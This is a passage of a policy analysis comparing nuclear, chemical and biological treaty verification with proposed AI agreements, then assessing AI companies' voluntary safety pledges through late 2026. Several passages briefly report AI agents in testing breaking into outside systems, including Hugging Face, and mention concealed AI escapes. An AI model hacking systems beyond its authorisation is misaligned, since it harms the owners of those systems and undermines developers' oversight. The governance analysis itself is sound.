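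The American–Chinese channel for AI incidents resembles the nuclear convention, and it too will probably work best for incidents that outsiders can detect. Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself, much as the Swedes noticed the fallout, and a developer has little reason to stay silent when the victim already knows. If engineers stop an escape inside their own company, other countries have no such evidence of it. California's lawsuit also gives developers a reason not to report such an escape, since it relies partly on what OpenAI allegedly told the state. An AI body with the WHO's power to follow up unofficial reports could at least question a government after an employee leaked information.

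### Inspecting nuclear plants

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons in return for a share in civilian nuclear technology. IAEA inspectors check that they keep this promise by measuring uranium and plutonium, sealing containers and installing cameras, which are known as "safeguards". The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967, including the United States and China, kept their weapons, and they open to inspectors only the sites they choose.

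Countries with large civilian nuclear industries worried that inspections would expose their commercial secrets. The United States offered to accept inspections of its own civilian plants too, so that its companies would not have an advantage. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a State Department analysis, calls this offer critical to persuading Germany and Japan to accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan now hosts some of the most intrusive monitoring in the world. In a June 2026 statement to the IAEA's board, Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna described a laboratory that Japan and the agency run together inside a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. It also described instruments at another plant that send readings to the agency without an inspector present.

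The original system had a major gap because inspectors mostly looked at what a state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had a large secret weapons programme. Annual inspections of its declared sites had missed almost all of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

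IAEA members did not close the gap until 1997, when they agreed on a model Additional Protocol after what *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes as a five-year effort. A state that adopts the protocol gives inspectors much more information and lets them visit places it has not declared, often at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also take swabs to look for traces of nuclear material. Adoption is voluntary. By June 2026, 140 states had both the protocol and a full safeguards agreement in force. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states that had the full agreement but not the protocol at the end of 2024.

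North Korea shows how a state can leave the treaty. It joined in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and it refused to let them visit two suspect sites. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor. When that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored those sanctions.

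Iran has stayed in the treaty, but inspectors have lost access to its most important sites. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. Iran told the agency that month that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards legally untenable, according to IAEA (2026). In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). By November inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, and nobody outside Iran could say what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A government considering AI inspections could conclude from Iran's experience that declaring its sites would not protect them from attack and might help an attacker.

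The comparison that Norway's prime minister drew between an AI institution and the IAEA works best for chips, which inspectors could count much as they measure uranium. It works much less well in other ways:

- The nuclear treaty exempts the leading powers from compulsory inspection. An AI treaty that did the same would miss nearly all the frontier developers.
- Uranium has a measurable danger line. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to 5% or less, and a bomb takes about 90%. Nobody has an equivalent number for an AI model.
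- A stolen kilogram of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts. A thief can copy a model and leave the original where it was.
- The agency needed six years to respond to Iraq's deception. AI developers now release several generations of models in that time.

A country that left an AI treaty could also keep everything it had, including chips it had obtained by joining, just as North Korea kept its nuclear facilities and materials when it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

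### Chemical factories and biology laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that states will open private companies to international inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites as well as commercial plants that handle chemicals a state could turn into weapons. Governments negotiated the convention for over a decade and signed it in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. It had 193 parties in December 2025, and by 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*.

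American chemical companies helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied the Senate to approve it, partly because members must restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The companies could also tolerate the inspections, because confirming that a plant is not making a banned substance usually does not require knowing the recipe for its actual product. A company can also cover sensitive equipment or switch off computer screens during the visit. Congress still added protections, barring inspectors from taking samples out of the country and letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

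The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse and must let the inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. In April 2018, after a chemical attack in Syria, the United States and its allies fired missiles at sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist quoted in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), asked why the United States had not demanded an inspection if it knew so much about the sites. One likely reason is that the accused state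 might move the evidence in time and then use the clean result to claim innocence. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and could face a demand to inspect its own bases in return.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American military action, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons, and members suspended its voting rights in 2021. In January 2026, after the government had fallen, inspectors visited a military base to examine items the old government had never declared. The OPCW had advised the new authorities to secure these items because some might qualify as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026).

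The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, bans biological weapons but has no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant laboratories, visits to them and investigations of suspected breaches.

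In July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention supported the chairman's draft as a basis for a decision (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*). The United States rejected it on July 25. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" (U.S. State Department, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). They might have failed anyway, because some other governments were withholding agreement to win changes that would have weakened the convention. About 190 states now belong to the convention, and it still has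 no inspectors.

The United States had accepted inspectors in its chemical plants in 1997 but refused them in its biology laboratories in 2001. This was partly because George W. Bush, who distrusted such treaties, had replaced Bill Clinton. But the technologies also differ. An army needs tonnes of a nerve agent and a sizeable plant to make it, whereas a biologist can grow a dangerous culture from a tiny sample with ordinary equipment, destroy it before an inspection and grow it again afterwards. An inspector could therefore visit a drug company, see its most valuable research and still be unable to tell whether it was complying.

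AI has something in common with both. A data centre full of chips is large, costly and hard to move, like a chemical plant. A trained model is like the culture, because someone can delete it before an inspection and restore a copy later. The ideas behind a new training method, like a drug company's research, are what the owner most wants to protect, and an inspector might have to see them to judge what the developer is doing. A treaty on chips could therefore borrow from the chemical convention, but a treaty on research methods would face Mahley's objections.

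### Nuclear tests and missiles

The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States began talks on a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. They could not agree on how to check for underground explosions, which could look like earthquakes on instruments abroad. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union, which suspected the inspections would be used for spying, offered at most three. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the ban and finished the treaty in under two weeks. The three countries signed it on August 5, 1963.

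The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. A 1996 treaty also bans underground tests, and a worldwide network of sensors now monitors for them. The 1996 treaty has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. In February 2026 an American diplomat accused China of testing in secret.

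States have also let rivals' inspectors onto their nuclear bases. New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each country to make 18 inspections a year. For ten of these, inspectors could arrive at an active base at short notice, choose a missile and count its warheads (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*, 2017). The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

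Inspections under the New START nuclear treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023, Russian President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded that Washington stop supporting Ukraine. The U.S. State Department (2025) found that Russia had violated the treaty by blocking inspections and withholding data, and the United States responded by withholding its own data.

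Even so, Russia seems to have stayed close to the limits. *The Aftermath* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) cites American assessments that Russia made no large-scale move above them, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. American officials made these assessments using satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors.

The New START treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without verification, but Trump let it lapse and wanted a new treaty that included China. On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations on limits had begun by December. The association campaigns for disarmament and called the summit a missed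 opportunity.

New START is a closer precedent for an American–Chinese AI treaty than the IAEA because both parties were rivals and both accepted inspections. Its end is discouraging because the inspections stopped over a dispute unrelated to missiles. China similarly suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, as the Federation of American Scientists also notes. AI inspectors in Shanghai or California could lose their access over a dispute about Taiwan, even if both countries had kept all their AI commitments.

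Arms control specialists disagree about what to try next. The Federation of American Scientists considers on-site inspections politically implausible for now and favours a system in which rivals make it easier for each other's satellites to count launchers and bombers. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, instead wants a binding treaty that requires inspections and information-sharing but sets no numerical limits. Such a treaty could suit AI, where governments cannot yet agree on what to limit. But each side would expose itself to scrutiny without getting any restraint in return, so it would have to consider a clearer picture of its rival worth that exposure.

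### Does high compliance mean that treaties work?

States keep most of their treaty promises, usually without the threat of punishment. In the 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that enforcement matters little. In their view, states break treaties mostly because the text is unclear, they lack the means to comply or circumstances have changed. The scholars recommended talks, technical help and making states' behaviour more visible.

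Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign. If they mostly sign treaties that ask for little, they will mostly comply, and their high compliance rate is no evidence of how they would behave under a demanding treaty. The paper measures a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

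The paper illustrates the argument with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain from cutting tariffs together, but each gains more by cheating, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get deeper. In this example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

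The early missile treaties fit this account. The first, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers at what the two sides already had or were building. The second, in 1979, let each side's total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s made deep cuts, and its members cheated often. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding firmly to the ones they caught.

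Some treaties do not fit the theory of Downs and colleagues. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their medium-range missiles, and in 1991 to cut long-range warheads by about 40%, with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so Moscow might have made some of these cuts anyway. This may be right, but it makes their theory hard to refute. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a defender of the theory can call almost any successful treaty shallow. Russia's conduct after 2023 is consistent with either view, because it may have kept to the limits out of respect for them or because it did not want many more warheads.

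The best reply from supporters of modest agreements is that such agreements can become stricter over time. The first version of the Montreal Protocol, in 1987, required countries to halve their production of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Within three years, its members had agreed to stop making them. Nuclear safeguards became stricter after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. World trade rules originally let the losing country block a panel's decision, but later rules made approval of retaliation almost automatic.

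Downs and colleagues accept that agreements become more demanding over time, but point out that enforcement usually has to grow too. Their most useful example for AI comes from shipping. From 1954, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments changed the rule and required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that crews no longer had to wash oil out with it. A port inspector could see whether a ship had the tanks, and could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the owner about $20,000, and almost every owner complied.

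The tanker owners were private companies, and the equipment cost them money. Compliance improved because governments switched from policing what crews did far out at sea to regulating equipment that inspectors could check in port. The same reasoning favours rules on chips or secure logs over a speed limit on self-improvement. But the tanks themselves prevented most of the pollution, whereas a chip with good records can still be used to train a dangerous model.

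An American–Chinese incident channel would be a shallow agreement. Even if both countries used it faithfully for five years, that would be weak evidence that they would comply with a limit on training. It could still help build a deeper agreement by giving officials shared definitions and people to call, but deepening an agreement takes years. The tanker rules took 24 years to become effective, and even the Montreal Protocol took three years to go from a cut to a ban.

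### What made states accept

The table sets the main cases side by side. Most membership figures are from 2025 or 2026.

| Arrangement | Time to reach agreement | Members | Could others detect a breach without inspectors? | What inspectors may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Five years of talks; under two weeks once underground tests were out | About 125 | Yes | Nothing |
| Nuclear accident notices, 1986 | Five months after Chernobyl | 136, including four organisations | Yes, for large releases | Nothing |
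| Health regulations, 2005 | Two years after SARS | 196 before the US left the WHO | Often, but late | Nothing without consent |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Six years after Iraq's programme came to light | 140 with a full safeguards agreement | Sometimes | Declared sites and some others |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Over a decade | 193 | Seldom | Military sites and commercial plants; any site on challenge |
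| Biological weapons protocol | Failed after six years | None | Seldom | Laboratories, under the draft |
| New START, 2010 | One year | Two, until it expired in 2026 | Launchers yes, warheads only roughly | Missile, submarine and bomber bases |

States agreed fastest when outsiders could already detect a serious breach, as with fallout from nuclear tests, so the treaty exposed almost nothing new. Where states did accept inspectors, the inspectors could usually answer a narrow question, such as how many warheads a missile carried, without learning much else. At least in the American view, inspections under the biological weapons protocol could not do this. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares nuclear, chemical and biological agreements with export controls, concludes that an AI agreement may need on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. That would give inspectors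 more access than most of these treaties did, and owners would most resist showing their code.

Rewards also helped persuade states to accept monitoring. Members of the nuclear treaty gained civilian technology, and members of the chemical convention kept their chemical trade. The leading powers accepted the nuclear treaty partly because it let them keep their own weapons. A useful AI treaty could not exempt the United States and China in the same way, so it would have to offer them something else, such as restraint by the other country or, for China, access to chips.

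Private ownership and rapid change look like smaller obstacles to an AI treaty than copying does. Inspectors already visit chemical companies every year, and governments can update a list of banned substances without rewriting the chemical weapons treaty. But while inspectors can watch a state burn its stock of nerve gas and know that stock is gone, they can't be sure that a developer who deletes a model has kept no copy. An AI treaty would therefore have to control the chips needed to train and run models, rather than rely on the destruction of models.

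Based on this record, the United States and China are most likely to accept a duty to report incidents that cross borders. They could plausibly accept a count of chips at civilian data centres if the reward is large enough and military sites are excluded. Inspection of research, which a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement would probably require, most resembles the biological protocol. Seven cases are too few to prove any of this, and they leave out treaties that governments never tried to negotiate.

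A disaster could change the order, since Chernobyl, SARS and the discovery in Iraq all pushed governments to act. But it might not be enough for the most intrusive measures. In the autumn of 2001, a few months after the United States rejected the biological protocol, anthrax mailed to American politicians and journalists killed five people. The United States rejected the protocol again that November, at a conference on the convention.

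## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI companies have mostly kept their promises to test models and publish safety documents. They have a much worse record on their most demanding promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe. By mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened or withdrawn it. A kept promise is evidence of self-policing only if the company would have behaved differently without the promise, a problem Downs and colleagues raised about shallow treaties.

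### The White House commitments of 2023

President Biden announced the first set of promises in July 2023. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed at once, and nine more had joined by July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, sharing information about risks, guarding unreleased models against theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best available at the time, and the White House did not set up a way to check whether companies kept them.

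*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments, using what each company had published up to the end of 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model, and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that the largest developers founded and fund, took the top six places.

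The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Their average score on this was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

That result is less alarming than it looks, because a company that keeps its security arrangements private scores zero even if they are excellent, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Some of the companies that scored zero also mostly do not build their own models, and had little to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that companies could disclose more without harming their security. They are probably right, since a company can confirm that it restricts access to its model weights without describing how.

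A score based on companies' own documents can also be too high. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. It dissolved the team within a year. Jan Leike, who co-led it, wrote as he left that the team had been struggling to get computing power. That promise was not one of the eight, so it did not affect OpenAI's score.

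A year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review asked the original signatories what they had done (*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, 2024). It rated their testing as good and said their information-sharing needed more work. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that the companies were in effect "writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

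### The Seoul commitments and the missing reports

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises, and a few others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would "not ... develop or deploy a model or system at all".

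Many of the signatories met the deadline. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit. Musk's xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed under its old name, Zhipu, had not published frameworks by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

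Publishing a framework by the deadline fulfills only part of the promise, since the document can be vague. In 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best features of every framework would still have scored only 52%. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a company with a low score has a weak framework but may still have kept its promise.

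Companies have also released new models without the safety reports that are supposed to accompany them. The White House signatories had promised a report for every significant release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, in March 2025 and published a report about three weeks later, explaining that the early release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report about six weeks later.

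Each company had an excuse that the wording of its promises arguably allowed. The Seoul text called for transparency but set no deadline for reports, and the White House text covered only "significant" models without defining the word. SB 53 has made such excuses harder to use in California since January 2026, because it requires these disclosures by the time a model is released.

### What the newest grades show

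The Future of Life Institute's index assesses nine developers on much more than their pledges. Seven outside reviewers read evidence available up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to the treatment of whistleblowers. They gave letter grades, which the institute averaged. Five of the companies also answered the institute's survey.

| Company | Overall, late 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Framework public by June 2026? |
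|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No |

The reviewers had two main complaints about the frameworks. Companies rarely state a danger threshold as a number, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The frameworks also often leave it unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and xAI's names nobody with the authority to decide.

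The institute is not a neutral examiner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. A careful company could reasonably decline to do either. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers add their own safeguards. That may explain part of Mistral's low grade, but not why it has no framework.

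The index also depends mostly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish the details. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, so a drop from C+ to C between editions may partly reflect a change in the panel's judgment.

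The events of July 2026 show that such grades may be a poor guide to what happens inside a company. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad range of tests. That same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, OpenAI's main weakness was how managers responded to warnings, which no published framework would reveal. Anthropic, which had the best overall grade, later disclosed four break-ins by its own models.

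One finding in the index did point to the problem. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after it had been widely used inside the company. The reviewers criticised this because the risks of that internal use went largely unexamined.

### What became of the promise to stop

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advance faster than its protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment.

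The policy did change what Anthropic did at least once. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices build biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger protections of level 3. These included filters that sometimes block legitimate scientists, which has a commercial cost. But the security standard Anthropic met was easier than the one it had originally set, because eight days before the release it had dropped the requirement to withstand sophisticated insiders.

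On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. It gave several reasons:

- If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company. Careful developers would lose their influence, and the world could end up less safe.
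- Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, according to Futurism.
- The company told Business Insider that it faced "heightened competition" and that governments had not regulated the industry effectively, according to Firstpost.

The argument about rivals is serious. If one of five leading developers stops, the other four may well continue, and the first will have less say in what they do. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had larger rivals. People needed the promise most in a close race, which is when Anthropic withdrew it. The company also had an obvious commercial interest in being free to continue.

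People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. In Anthropic's defence, every version of the policy allowed for revisions, and the company had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Nobody has shown that it trained a model in violation of the rule while the rule was in force. It is fairer to say that Anthropic repealed the promise than that it broke it, though the result is much the same for anyone who had relied on it.

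Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced a promise about the company's actions with commitments to disclose information. It provides for regular risk reports, outside review of those reports and a public roadmap for safety work, and it makes recommendations for the whole industry. Outsiders can check disclosures more easily, but the company does not have to stop if a report finds a serious danger. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, so anyone checking its conduct has to establish which version applied at the time.

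OpenAI had loosened its own framework in April 2025 by adding a clause that allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause less reckless than a simple right to copy the least careful company, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

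The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's change for undermining safety frameworks generally. The dates do not fully support this, since OpenAI added its clause ten months before Anthropic's change. Another reviewer, Stuart Russell, said in a statement the institute published with the index that companies now plan to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The revised frameworks leave room for that, but they do not show that any company intends it.

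The Seoul commitments make these changes harder to defend. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, and they did not make this conditional on what rivals did. A framework under which a company only considers stopping, or stops only if its competitors do, falls short of that promise. The companies could answer that they set the thresholds themselves and may move them, but that would mean the promise never restricted them much.

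AI companies have retreated from their written promises, but they still sometimes pause training. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in 2026 after their agents broke into outside systems, and Fortune reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* letter. But each company decided for itself when to pause and when to resume.

### When Anthropic reached its own threshold

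The revised policy had its most important test in November 2026. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that greatly speeds up AI research, whether the company has observed the speedup or only expects it. On November 10, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. It based the judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

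In the announcement, Anthropic admitted that it had reached a danger point it defined in advance, which is what a framework is supposed to make a company do. It could have waited, arguing that current models fell short of it. But the statement is weaker evidence of self-policing than it seems, because securities law punishes companies that leave important risks out of such filings. METR had also published its own assessment five days earlier. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

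The 2023 policy required a company to pause if it crossed a threshold without adequate protections. Under the new policy, Anthropic could announce the crossing, continue training and sell its shares nine days later. The 14-day wait Anthropic announced that month was voluntary.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he prefers for AI. The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, which fills about a page. Each company accepts "four layers of controls and audits":

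1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, with special attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work and fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

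The controls must also prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links this wording to the break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed over the summer. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards and accepted that it might one day make sense to turn these steps into law.

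The accord does not name auditors, set deadlines or provide penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also prescribes no common testing method. It does not require the companies to publish the auditors' findings. The accord calls only for an auditor or evaluator, who could work entirely from outside the companies, so Sanger (2026) overstated it in writing that they had agreed to embed outside experts with the power to blow the whistle.

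Officials added dates at a meeting with the companies on December 3, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
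| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, but the pledges remain voluntary. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline it does set before anyone outside had assessed any of its controls. The board review is an even weaker commitment, since the companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

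Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be policing each other, although under its text each company mainly polices itself. Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who opposes heavy regulation, said the accord was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. He has a point about speed, but a domestic law would not need China's consent either.

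Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, disagreed with Sacks. He told Sanger that Biden's officials knew at the time that voluntary pledges would not be enough, which was why Biden followed them with the executive order that Trump later revoked. Buchanan was defending his own administration's record and has consulted for Anthropic, which wants legislation. But his account fits the text of the commitments, which were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

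The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised the accord as a flexible alternative to licensing, since companies choose their own auditors and the Federal Trade Commission might punish them for breaking public promises. But it criticised the text for not stating which agency decides whether controls are "robust", or what sanctions a company could face. It feared an administration could use this vagueness to punish companies it disliked. It also noted that smaller developers had no say, and that a new laboratory could decline to sign.

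### Do pledges change what companies do?

Critics of the accord say it commits the signatories only to what they already do. Sanger says this of many of the executives who signed, and it is fairly accurate for Anthropic and OpenAI but less so for the others. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in June 2026 that Google DeepMind had no formal audit, and that outsiders could not tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They found no auditing mechanism in Meta's framework and no oversight body of any kind in xAI's. An outside auditor and a board committee with real authority would be new for these companies. The accord may therefore improve practices most at the signatories where they are weakest, provided those companies appoint people willing to object.

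Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who co-wrote the 2025 grading study, told MIT Technology Review that it was unclear whether companies would have taken the same steps without the 2023 commitments. High scores don't resolve this, because Anthropic and OpenAI were testing their models with outside experts before they signed and would have earned some of their points without promising anything. To measure the effect of a pledge, researchers would need to compare companies before and after signing, or compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute made either comparison.

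The Seoul commitments provide better evidence that a pledge can change behaviour. In early 2024 only a few companies had a safety framework. Several large ones published their first within days of one another in February 2025, just before the deadline, so the deadline probably had something to do with it. GovAI notes that company frameworks then served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. A legislature can more easily require something that companies already produce, and companies find it harder to call the requirement impossible.

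In 2026 Trump dropped a planned order on voluntary reviews of new AI models. According to The Standard, Politico reported that Sacks had warned beforehand that the reviews might become mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the order, which Musk denied. If these reports are right, some influential people in the industry oppose voluntary pledges because they expect them to lead to laws.

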